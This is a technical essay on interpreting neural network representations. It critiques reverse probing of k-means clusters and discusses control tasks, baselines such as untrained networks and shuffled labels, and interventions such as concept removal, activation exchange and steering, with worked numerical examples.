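Random mistakes lower the score, as the example with 10 per cent label errors showed. Mistakes that the expert shares with the probed network can raise it. Suppose a network divides 100 photographs into two clusters of 50. One holds 40 photographs of snow and 10 of white sand, which the network treats as snow. If the expert also labels the sand "snow", its label predicts the cluster perfectly and the score is 1 bit. With correct labels, the 60 photographs without snow include 10 from the first cluster, and the score is

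1 − 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.61 bits.

The better labels give the lower score, and the difference consists entirely of a mistake that two networks have in common.

Shared mistakes are plausible because networks with the same architecture may well confuse the same things. Most of the probed networks are ResNet-50s, and so are the scene classifier and the core of the texture and material classifiers. Laina and colleagues didn't test for shared mistakes, so we don't know how much they add to the scores.

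Shared mistakes probably don't determine the ranking, though. Human labels can't share a network's mistakes in this way, and when Laina and colleagues tested five networks with ImageNet's human-assigned categories alone and then with the other concepts alone, the networks ranked in the same order both times.

A researcher could check for shared mistakes by having people correct the labels for a sample of photographs, then seeing which clusters contain the errors. Errors spread evenly over the clusters only add noise, but if they are concentrated in a few clusters, as the white sand is, the network probably makes them too. Replacing an expert with one that has a different architecture and training data would take less work, although two experts can also share a mistake.

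### The number of clusters

When Laina and colleagues varied K from 500 to 3,000, the ranking stayed mostly the same from 1,000 upwards. MoCo-v3, OBoW and DeepCluster-v2 lead throughout, but less than a point of NMI separates them at K = 1,000 and their scores converge as K grows, so their order at K = 1,000 doesn't mean much.

The scores themselves do depend on K, and they don't all move in the same direction. These are the results for SeLa-v1, with the NMI that chance alone would produce, worked out from the published NMI and AMI:

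| K | NMI | AMI | Top-1 accuracy (%) | NMI expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59.91 | 49.02 | 41.22 | about 21 |
| 3,000 | 64.66 | 37.37 | 33.05 | about 44 |

The concepts describe 3,000 clusters better than 1,000 according to NMI, but worse according to accuracy and AMI. Chance agreement is much higher with 3,000 clusters, and it rose by far more than NMI did.

This correction also reveals a probable misprint in Laina and colleagues' results, which give SCAN's own 1,000 clusters an NMI and an AMI of 73.76 each. The two could be equal only if chance agreement were negligible, which it never is with this many clusters. The AMI should be about 67.

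AMI removes the effect of chance, but AMI scores at different values of K still aren't comparable. With 3,000 clusters, there are three for every ImageNet category, and distinguishing those three requires finer concepts than the list contains. Researchers should use the same K for every network, report AMI, and repeat the comparison for several values of K.

### Other collections of photographs

To test whether their results hold beyond ImageNet, Laina and colleagues used four of the networks to cluster scene photographs from Places-365. They fitted new probes using that dataset's scene categories instead of ImageNet's. With K = 1,000, the NMI was 54.81 for MoCo-v2, 56.72 for SeLa-v2, 57.96 for SwAV and 58.30 for DeepCluster-v2. The ranking generally holds, as they say, although SwAV and SeLa-v2 changed places.

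All four Places-365 scores are roughly 10 points or more below those for ImageNet. This could be because the networks' groups of scenes make less sense to people than their groups of objects. It could also be because the probes had less information to work with, since Places-365 has only 365 human-assigned categories and ImageNet has 1,000. The four scores are consistent with either explanation.

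In another test, they applied the clusters and probes from ImageNet, without refitting them, to ObjectNet, a collection of photographs designed to make objects hard to recognize by showing them in unusual positions and surroundings. These probes used only the concepts beyond ImageNet's categories, because those categories don't include many of ObjectNet's objects. The table shows five of the six networks tested.

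| Network | Accuracy, ImageNet (%) | Accuracy, ObjectNet (%) | NMI, ImageNet | NMI, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 40.30 | 12.67 | 60.14 | 26.73 |
| SwAV | 45.73 | 17.71 | 62.75 | 26.39 |
| OBoW | 46.92 | 12.23 | 64.82 | 27.45 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 47.20 | 19.73 | 63.25 | 26.84 |
| SeLa-v2 | 47.62 | 20.61 | 62.88 | 25.32 |

Accuracy fell by more than half for every network. Laina and colleagues say the ranking stays roughly the same except for OBoW, but this is true only for accuracy. By NMI, OBoW is the best network on ObjectNet and SeLa-v2 is the worst, and their scores differ by about two points.

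The fall in accuracy could have at least three causes, because the test measures the experts, the clusters and the map together. The experts may fail to recognise a chair lying on its side. The network may put that chair in a cluster where it doesn't belong. Or the experts may be right and the network consistent, but the map may have relied on surroundings. For example, a map that uses "kitchen" to predict a cluster of frying pans fails when the pan is on a bed. Replacing the experts' labels with ObjectNet's own would remove the first cause, at least for object names.

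### Control tasks

With forward probes, a standard worry is that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They fitted probes to ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and fitted the same kind of probe again. If "cat" drew the tag for adverbs, every "cat" counted as an adverb. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

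| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe did almost as well on random labels as on grammatical ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer probably makes it easier to identify each word, which helps with both tasks.

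*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, but other papers criticise these tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is an unnaturally simple memorisation task, because a word like "love" always has the same tag, whereas in real language it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A possible reason is that the representation itself contains the word's identity, so success on the control isn't all due to the probe.

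### A control task for reverse probes

A direct equivalent for a reverse probe would assign each ImageNet category a random cluster index and give every photograph the index of its category. A linear reverse probe would predict these indices with 100 per cent accuracy, because exactly one category entry is 1 for any photograph, and one large weight is enough to map that category to its cluster. MoCo-v3's probe has a real accuracy of 59.6 per cent, so its selectivity would be about −40, and every other network's would also be negative.

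This makes selectivity useless as a criterion here, but it reveals a weakness in the score. If a network had 500 clusters, each combining two categories paired at random, such as beagles and teapots, the probe would recover all 8.97 bits, although nobody would call the clusters meaningful. The score measures how consistently a network keeps the photographs of a category together, not whether the categories in a cluster have anything in common. The human test from 2020 is somewhat reassuring, because people could recognise clusters that mixed dozens of categories, which they presumably couldn't have done if the mixtures had been arbitrary.

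*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to control tasks that might help. It measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. The total includes the bits for describing or learning the probe and for correcting its errors, so a probe that has to memorise scores worse even if it is accurate. In a reverse probe, description length would distinguish two clusters that accuracy wouldn't. A single weight on "dog" could describe a cluster with all of ImageNet's dog breeds, while a cluster of a hundred unrelated categories would need a hundred weights.

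Shuffling the attribute vectors gives more useful controls. Shuffling them among all the photographs preserves how often each concept occurs and which concepts occur together, but removes any relationship between the concepts and the clusters. If a researcher then refits the probe, any remaining NMI is due to chance and overfitting. Most networks would easily beat this baseline, so it mainly helps detect faulty scoring.

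Shuffling the experts' labels within a category is a harder test. For example, every photograph of a French horn keeps the category "French horn", but the experts' labels are shuffled among these photographs. Some are still labelled "person", but not necessarily the ones with people in them. If the probe does better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, the experts' concepts carry information about the clusters beyond the category.

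Comparing against shuffled concepts would also help with interpreting the negative gains in the 2022 results, because a probe with shuffled concepts has as many weights to fit as one with the real concepts. If adding the real texture labels raised the NMI by 0.1 and adding shuffled ones lowered it by 0.4, the information in the real labels would account for a difference of 0.5.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether patching an activation vector from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis had a higher AUC with the real labels than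 with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Untrained networks, raw pixels and random centres

No amount of shuffling will show whether the groups come from training. For that, a researcher needs to run the whole procedure on something that hasn't learned anything:

| Baseline | What changes | What a higher score than the baseline suggests |
|---|---|---|
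| Shuffled attribute vectors | The link between photographs and concepts | The concepts say something about the clusters |
| Shuffling within categories | The link within each category | The experts' concepts add to the category |
| Untrained network | The weights are random | Training made the groups easier to describe |
| Raw pixels | There is no network | The network adds something to the image itself |
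| Random centres | K random photographs' vectors replace the k-means centres | K-means found groups that an arbitrary division would miss |

Laina and colleagues published no results for untrained networks or raw pixels. Clusters of raw pixels would probably score above zero, though only an experiment can show by how much, because concepts such as "snow", "sky" and the 11 colours are related to a photograph's brightness and colour. An untrained ResNet-50 would probably do somewhat better, because convolution responds to edges and textures even with random weights.

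Work on sparse autoencoders shows the risk of skipping this step. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then received passages with some words marked and used only the description to judge whether those were the words that activate the feature.

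The scores for trained and random weights overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for small models. Scores were near chance in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it occurred, so the test does detect a complete lack of structure.

One explanation is that the structure is already in the text. If an input vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder can still find features that are active on exactly the same words as before. Heap and colleagues use small simulations to extend the argument to nonlinear layers, and leave open how much of their result it explains.

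They did find one clear difference. Features in later layers of the trained models tended to respond to a wider range of words, while most features in the random models responded to one word or a few, whatever the layer. They claim only that a high average score isn't evidence that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

The same could easily happen with clusters of words. An untrained language model gives each word its own vector, so k-means would partly group its activations by word. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so some of these clusters would count as aligned with a grammatical tag even though the model has learned no grammar.

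Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one baseline the directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another they could move a limited distance from them. For autoencoders fitted to language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. In a test of editing the network's knowledge, the baselines scored 0.73 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72.

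The baseline that matched full training on interpretability started from random directions but still had plenty of room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which still allowed a similarity of about 0.6 with a meaningful direction, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02.

Their experiment with artificial data is more convincing. They built vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. A good fit to the activations is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the true directions.

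The last row of the table is the reverse-probe equivalent of randomising the autoencoder. If random centres scored about as well as k-means, the activations would still be organised by human concepts, but the boundaries between clusters would be largely arbitrary. Calling a cluster "the network's red-apple group" would then overstate the finding.

### Why forward probes can succeed on random networks

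*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that a forward probe will succeed on almost any network that is wide enough. Each unit in a random network computes a curved function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough different curves can approximate nearly any smooth quantity. A linear probe is such a weighted sum, so its success may only mean that the layer has many units.

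They show this with a small network whose input depends on two hidden numbers. With random weights and about 100 units, a linear probe already recovered both numbers almost perfectly. They then used an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from the two numbers. At 1,024 units, the numbers explained about 20 per cent of the variance in the random network. They explained 78 per cent in networks trained to output the numbers, or 99 per cent if training also penalised large weights. The linear probe's score was nearly perfect in all three cases.

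The share of variance needs a yardstick, because a few numbers can't explain everything in a layer that varies in hundreds of directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the activations' main directions, from largest to smallest, then r independent factors can explain at most

C = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where d is the number of units. Kutluozen and colleagues divide the explained variance by this ceiling. The entropy of the cluster index has a similar role in reverse probing, as the most that any list of concepts could explain.

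One test on real networks used cartoon scenes of four people and two animals, with the 12 coordinates of their positions as factors. On DINOv3, a forward probe explained 88 per cent of the variance in the positions, compared with 66 per cent for an untrained copy when the probe's penalty was chosen by cross-validation. In the other direction, the positions explained 18 per cent of the variance in DINOv3's activations and 2 per cent in the untrained copy's. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained network reached 35 per cent of the ceiling (the maximum possible) and the untrained one 5 per cent. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, trained networks reached 28 to 36 per cent of their ceilings, and untrained ones 7 to 11 per cent.

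So predicting activations from concepts separates trained from untrained networks much better here than a forward probe does. This is encouraging for reverse probing, which also predicts from concepts to representations, but reverse probing still needs a baseline. On dSprites and MPI3D, datasets in which a few object properties vary systematically, a forward probe did better on the trained network than on the untrained one, yet the properties explained a smaller share of the variance in the trained network's activations than in the untrained network's. The untrained networks' activations varied along very few directions, so a few properties could account for most of their variance. Some of these comparisons also reversed when the researchers encoded the properties differently.

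A score can also be low because the network represents a great deal besides the listed concepts. The large version of DINOv3 encodes the positions more accurately than the small version, with a forward probe R² of 0.914 rather than 0.855, but the positions explain only 16.9 per cent of the variance in its activity, compared with 25.7 per cent in the small version.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) is more optimistic about linear probes. Parts of a transformer, including its output layer, read activations through linear maps, and the paper proves that any feature such a map can read must lie in the same subspace in every context. Saurez, Lee and Har also trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear output layer instead of the usual linear one. The transformer reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations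 reached about 20 per cent. In some runs the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe worked as well.

This helps explain why linear probes often work on trained transformers, but it doesn't answer Kutluozen and colleagues. The theorem assumes that a linear map can recover the feature, which is already close to its conclusion. It doesn't show that the feature accounts for much of the variance, or that the network uses a feature whenever a probe can recover it.

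The cartoon scenes could also help with the problem that ObjectNet left open. Kutluozen and colleagues drew them in two styles, underwater and Wild West, with the same layout of people and animals in both. When they fitted a forward probe on one style and tested it on the other, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. A program draws every scene from known numbers, so a reverse probe fitted on one style and tested on the other would need no expert models, and any fall in its score would have to come from the clusters or the map.

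## Do these attributions show what the network uses?

A reverse probe can beat every baseline without showing what the network does with the concepts that describe its clusters. K-means depends only on how a layer's activations are spread out. The output depends on how later layers transform those activations, and a small difference between two inputs' activations can change the output when a large one doesn't. So the clusters can match a concept that has no influence on the output, even when a concept that barely affects the clusters determines the output.

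### A layer that groups by background and decides by animal

Suppose a network tells dogs from cats. Dogs and cats are equally common in its photographs, and half of each are on grass and half indoors. One layer has two units. The first outputs 3 on grass and −3 indoors. The second outputs 0.5 for a dog and −0.5 for a cat. Both have a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The final layer computes

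score = 0 × a₁ + 10 × a₂

and the answer is "dog" if the score is positive.

The background accounts for 97 per cent of the layer's variance, so k-means with two clusters puts the grass photographs in one, centred at (3, 0), and the indoor photographs in the other, centred at (−3, 0). A reverse probe with "grass" and "dog" on its list predicts the cluster perfectly. It gives "grass" a large weight and "dog" a weight of about zero.

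An intervention gives the opposite result. Swapping the values of a₁ between a grass photograph and an indoor photograph changes neither answer, but swapping the values of a₂ between a dog and a cat changes both.

| | Grass | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the layer's variance | 97% | 3% |
| Forward probe's accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Information about the cluster index (K = 2) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Answers that change after an exchange | 0% | 100% |

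With four clusters, k-means would also separate the animals, and "dog" would contribute the second of 2 bits. But real layers vary in many more ways. If ten independent yes-or-no properties each had a larger effect on the activations than the animal, k-means would need about 2,048 clusters to separate dogs from cats in every combination of those properties. Standardising the units wouldn't solve this if several units varied with the background and only one varied with the animal.

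### Removing a concept

One way to test for use is to delete a concept from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They fitted a linear classifier for a property, such as part of speech, and removed the direction it relied on. If w is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and h is an activation vector, the step is

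h′ = h − (w · h)w.

A property with many possible values has one such direction per value. They then fitted a new classifier to what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered vectors to the layer that predicts words.

Any large deletion may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

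| Property | Forward probe's accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before (%) | After removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

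A probe can easily tell where phrases start, yet deleting this information did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy. Deleting the coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random directions, which is good evidence that the predictions depend on it. The control gives little support to Elazar and colleagues' claim that grammatical relations are also important, because deleting them removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much. Across the six properties they studied, a forward probe's accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal (p = 0.87), although six is a small sample.

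The results also depend on the task. BERT's accuracy was 94 per cent here because it could see the words it was predicting, which are hidden during its training. With the words hidden, accuracy started at 57.7 per cent. Removing information about phrase starts lowered it to 56.9 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for removing random directions. Phrase boundaries may therefore matter slightly for guessing a missing word, or, as the researchers suggest, BERT may have used them mostly in earlier layers.

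Deletion shows that the network depends on something in the removed directions, but not necessarily on the named concept, because correlated properties may share those directions. To check, the researchers added the correct labels back and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92 per cent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74 per cent, evidently because the procedure had also removed a good deal of other information.

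### Exchanging activations between inputs

Exchanging activations is a more specific test, because researchers can predict the new output. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a dataset for such tests and used it on the language model Llama2-7B. They ran the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and copied part of its activations into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". If the copied part encodes the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French" after the same exchange.

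The dataset contains cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A method has to find the part of the activation vector that encodes one attribute. Its score combines two measures:

- **Cause** is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the second entity's value.
- **Iso** is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same.
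- **Disentangle** is the average of Cause and Iso.

The table gives the Disentangle scores for entities and for prompt wordings that the methods had not seen.

| What the exchange replaces | New entities (%) | New prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Main directions of variance (PCA) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
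| Directions trained to change the target (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions trained to change only the target (MDAS) | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that did nothing would have a Disentangle score of about 50, because its Cause would be about 0 and its Iso about 100 per cent. Of the methods in the table, only the two that use exchanges in training clearly beat that.

Some attributes were hard to separate with any supervised method. Changing a city's country also changed its language, and changing its latitude changed its longitude, though language and continent could be separated. Separation also depended on the layer. For the "country" directions that MDAS found, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A label such as "French-speaking" may therefore refer to something that the model doesn't represent separately from "in France", at least at some layers.

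### Adding a direction

Steering means adding a concept's direction v to an activation vector a:

a′ = a + αv.

TCAV calculates the effect of a very small step of this kind, while steering takes a step of size α and runs the rest of the network. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) applies steering to a DINOv3 network tuned to recognise individual gorillas in wildlife photographs. Training moved the vectors for photographs of the same gorilla closer together and used no labels for sex or age. A forward probe could still detect both in gorillas that were not in the training data, with an AUC of 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for being an adult.

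The researchers tested whether sex affects recognition by adding the probe's direction to the activations at a middle layer. They then took the most common identity among the five most similar photographs of other gorillas as the match. With α = 16, the match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24 per cent of the photographs. Random directions of the same length did this for less than 4 per cent.

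Fewer than 1 per cent of the steered photographs ended up unusually far from every real one, meaning farther than 99 per cent of real photographs are from their nearest neighbour. At α = 64, nearly all of them were that far away.

Steering by age worked much less well than steering by sex, although a probe could detect age almost as easily. The matches changed substantially only once many of the steered vectors no longer resembled real ones. Nolting and colleagues found that gorillas of the same age group form tighter clusters, and that pushing a photograph's vector out of such a cluster often makes it unlike real ones. A reverse probe would presumably describe these clusters largely by age, yet steering gives better evidence that the network uses sex. The network may still use age, since the probe's direction may be a poor way to change it.

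In the sex experiment, the researchers had to leave out each gorilla's own photographs, because these lie so close together that steering couldn't otherwise change the match. The experiment therefore shows that information along the sex direction affects which other gorillas look similar, but not that the network needs this information to recognise an individual. Part of the effect could also come from the presence of an infant rather than from sex, because heatmaps for some females highlighted the infant they were nursing.

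### How strongly a unit activates and how much it contributes

In the example with dogs and cats, a unit contributes its activation times its weight to the score, so the background unit contributes 3 × 0 = 0 and the animal unit contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5. A negative activation raises the score if its weight is also negative. *MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) criticises Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and similar methods for assuming that a unit matters more for a concept when it activates more strongly.

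The researchers' own method fits a linear map from a layer's activations to CLIP's vectors, so that the output is close to both CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the category the network predicted. They then put a single unit through this map and compare the resulting vector with the vectors for concept names.

For each ImageNet category, they doubled the activations of the five best-matching units or set them to zero. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with doubling first.

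| Method | ResNet-50, units | ViT-B/16, units | ResNet-50, autoencoder features | ViT-B/16, autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | +2.27 / −8.98 | −0.19 / −1.43 | +4.34 / −11.98 | +3.68 / −22.77 |
| CLIP-Dissect | +3.05 / −12.31 | +0.19 / −0.04 | +2.27 / −7.30 | +5.04 / −27.78 |
| MICLIP | +5.32 / −17.24 | +0.18 / −0.04 | +3.89 / −10.99 | +5.57 / −32.04 |

MICLIP clearly does best on single units in ResNet-50. No method has much effect on single units in the vision transformer. For ResNet-50's autoencoder features, choosing the strongest activations works slightly better than MICLIP.

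The clearest support for the criticism comes from a CLIP network. Setting the most active units to zero lowered accuracy by 23.3 points from 61.1 per cent, but doubling them also lowered it, by 8.1 points. These units matter a great deal to the network's accuracy, but apparently not because they represent the concept attributed to them.

A reverse probe describes what is in the input, which may make it worse at finding what affects the output. When Shi and colleagues fitted their map using only the images, doubling ResNet-50's units raised accuracy by 3.71 points and zeroing them lowered it by 12.63. When they used only the predicted categories, the effects were larger, at +5.71 and −17.98 points. For CLIP on texture photographs from another collection, the map fitted to images had the larger effects, and the map fitted to predictions generalised badly.

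Accuracy on a category could also rise just because the network chooses that category more often, whatever the photograph shows. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) show why this matters in *NEAT*. They gave GPT-2 large short biographies and compared the probabilities of masculine and feminine next words. They then disabled the units with the largest effect on masculine words relative to feminine ones. With 11 units disabled, accuracy on men's biographies fell from 98.4 to 5.0 per cent, while accuracy on women's rose from 95.1 to 99.2 per cent.

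The average accuracy was then 52 per cent, so the model was choosing feminine words for nearly every biography. The units evidently promote masculine words, but this test doesn't show whether they carry information about the person in the biography.

Kavuri and colleagues also used k-means to group units with similar activations, then disabled the whole cluster with the largest average effect. The damage was no longer specific to one gender. Accuracy fell to 63.7 per cent for men and 40.8 per cent for women in the setting labelled "cluster of 10", and to 16.8 and 9.7 per cent in "cluster of 100". One likely reason the damage affected both genders is that units with similar activations can contribute very differently to the output.

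However, these numbers are hard to interpret. The method section describes them as the number of clusters, but the discussion treats them as the number of disabled units. Also, a model that had lost all information about gender would still average 50 per cent when choosing between two answers. An average of 13 per cent would mean that disabling units made the model reliably choose the wrong gender, unless the scoring differed from the description.

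### Moving an input to another cluster

Intervening on a cluster of inputs is awkward because researchers compute the k-means cluster index in their analysis and the network never does. Researchers can switch on a code that is built into a network, but they can change a cluster index only by changing the activations, and there are several ways to do so.

The simplest intervention is to replace an activation vector with its cluster's centre. In the dog and cat example, the vector for every grass photograph becomes (3, 0), which gives a score of 0. The network can no longer tell dogs from cats in these photographs because the replacement removes the information about the animal, which the cluster didn't record. This failure therefore isn't evidence that the cluster matters.

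Adding the difference between two centres preserves the variation within a cluster. The difference from grass to indoors is (−6, 0), which correctly leaves the answers unchanged. But this works only because the animal and the background are independent in the example. If 90 per cent of the dogs are on grass and 90 per cent of the cats are indoors, k-means still separates the backgrounds, but the centres become (3, 0.4) and (−3, −0.4), and the difference becomes (−6, −0.8). A dog on grass at (3, 0.5) then moves to (−3, −0.3), and the answer changes to "cat". Moving every photograph to the other cluster changes 90 per cent of the answers, although the final layer ignores the background.

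Real clusters differ in many properties at once, as the French horns with and without players probably do. Differences between averages can also be misleading. In the gorilla study, the direction from one sex's average to the other's had an AUC of only 0.77, compared with 0.91 for the fitted probe.

A third option is to copy the whole activation vector from an input in the other cluster. The vector is realistic, but it replaces everything the layer encodes about the original input. In the test by Huang and colleagues, this kind of exchange scored about 40 per cent because it couldn't change one attribute without changing others.

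### Activations that the network never produces

Interventions, unlike probes, can put a network into a state that no real input causes, and its behaviour there may be no evidence of how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. An intervention that combines the first activation from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

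Some unnatural states are harmless. Setting the background unit to 100 would be very unnatural, but the final layer multiplies it by zero. Others can activate parts of the network that are normally silent. In one of the paper's examples, four activations feed three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The input belongs to class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive and to class B otherwise. Class A has two possible activation vectors, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with sums of 0.25 and 0.5. Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both with a sum of 0. The third unit outputs 0 for all four.

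The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the sum rises to 0.5. The answer changes to class A, as a researcher would hope, but only because u₃ is now active, and the network does not process any natural input of either class this way.

This is the same operation as moving an input from one k-means centre to another. Class A's average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), has a sum of 0, so the network would assign it to class B. Replacing an activation vector with its cluster's centre can therefore produce a vector that the network doesn't classify as a member of the cluster.

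Checking that altered activations stay close to natural ones may not be enough to catch misleading interventions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they knew which interventions depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions and tested whether distance from natural activations could identify the successes that relied on a hidden pathway. In a task about gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUC between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing, because the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

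The gorilla study's check also uses distance to the nearest neighbour, but it measures this in the final vectors instead of at the layer where the researchers intervened. The check can show that steering hasn't wrecked a vector, but the steered network may still have reached its answer in an abnormal way.

Searching for the most effective directions can make the problem worse. Liu and Chen ran DAS on the modified models. For the three kinds of added pathway that pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes in the pronoun task came mostly through those pathways. This is a reason for caution about the best methods in RAVEL, which belong to the same family as DAS.

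It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on units being outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did in one setting, where the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. These figures could miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

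Comparing two equally unnatural interventions helps rule out general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used this control in the language model Gemma 3.

This 2026 paper reports experiments that copied activations at two neighbouring positions in the text. The altered activations were equally close to the originals at both positions (a cosine similarity of 0.999). Copying at the first position restored 24.3 per cent of the model's stated confidence, while copying at the second restored none (−1.4 per cent). General disruption would have affected both positions, but a hidden pathway that starts at the first could still explain the difference.

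### What a fair test would need

A fair test of a cluster's label has to start with an output. Laina and colleagues clustered the final activations of networks trained without labels, so there are no later layers that could be tested for their use of the concepts. A researcher has to supply a task, such as classifying inputs from their activations or searching for similar photographs, as in the gorilla study. The result then applies to the network together with that task.

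For the French horns, the researcher could pair photographs that match on every listed concept except "person" and average the differences between their activations. Matching matters here as it did in the dog and cat example, where comparing grass and indoor photographs of the same animal gives (−6, 0) even when most dogs are on grass. Adding the average difference to the activations of new photographs of horns without players should move them into the cluster with players. Forward probes for the other concepts should still give the same results, and the network's output should change as the researcher predicted.

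Random directions of the same length are a useful but weak control, because most of them have little to do with anything the network uses. Directions for other concepts that vary just as much between photographs would be a stronger control. The researcher should also check for units that become active only after the intervention, and repeat the test with activations copied from real photographs.

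To test whether the cluster boundary itself matters, the researcher can compare a step that crosses it with a step of the same length and direction that doesn't. If both change the output by the same amount, the network may use the concept, but the k-means boundary doesn't correspond to a boundary in the network.

The test should include concepts that the reverse probe gives almost no weight. In the dog and cat example, a researcher who intervened only on the concepts that describe the clusters would test "grass", find no effect, and not discover that the answer depends on the animal.
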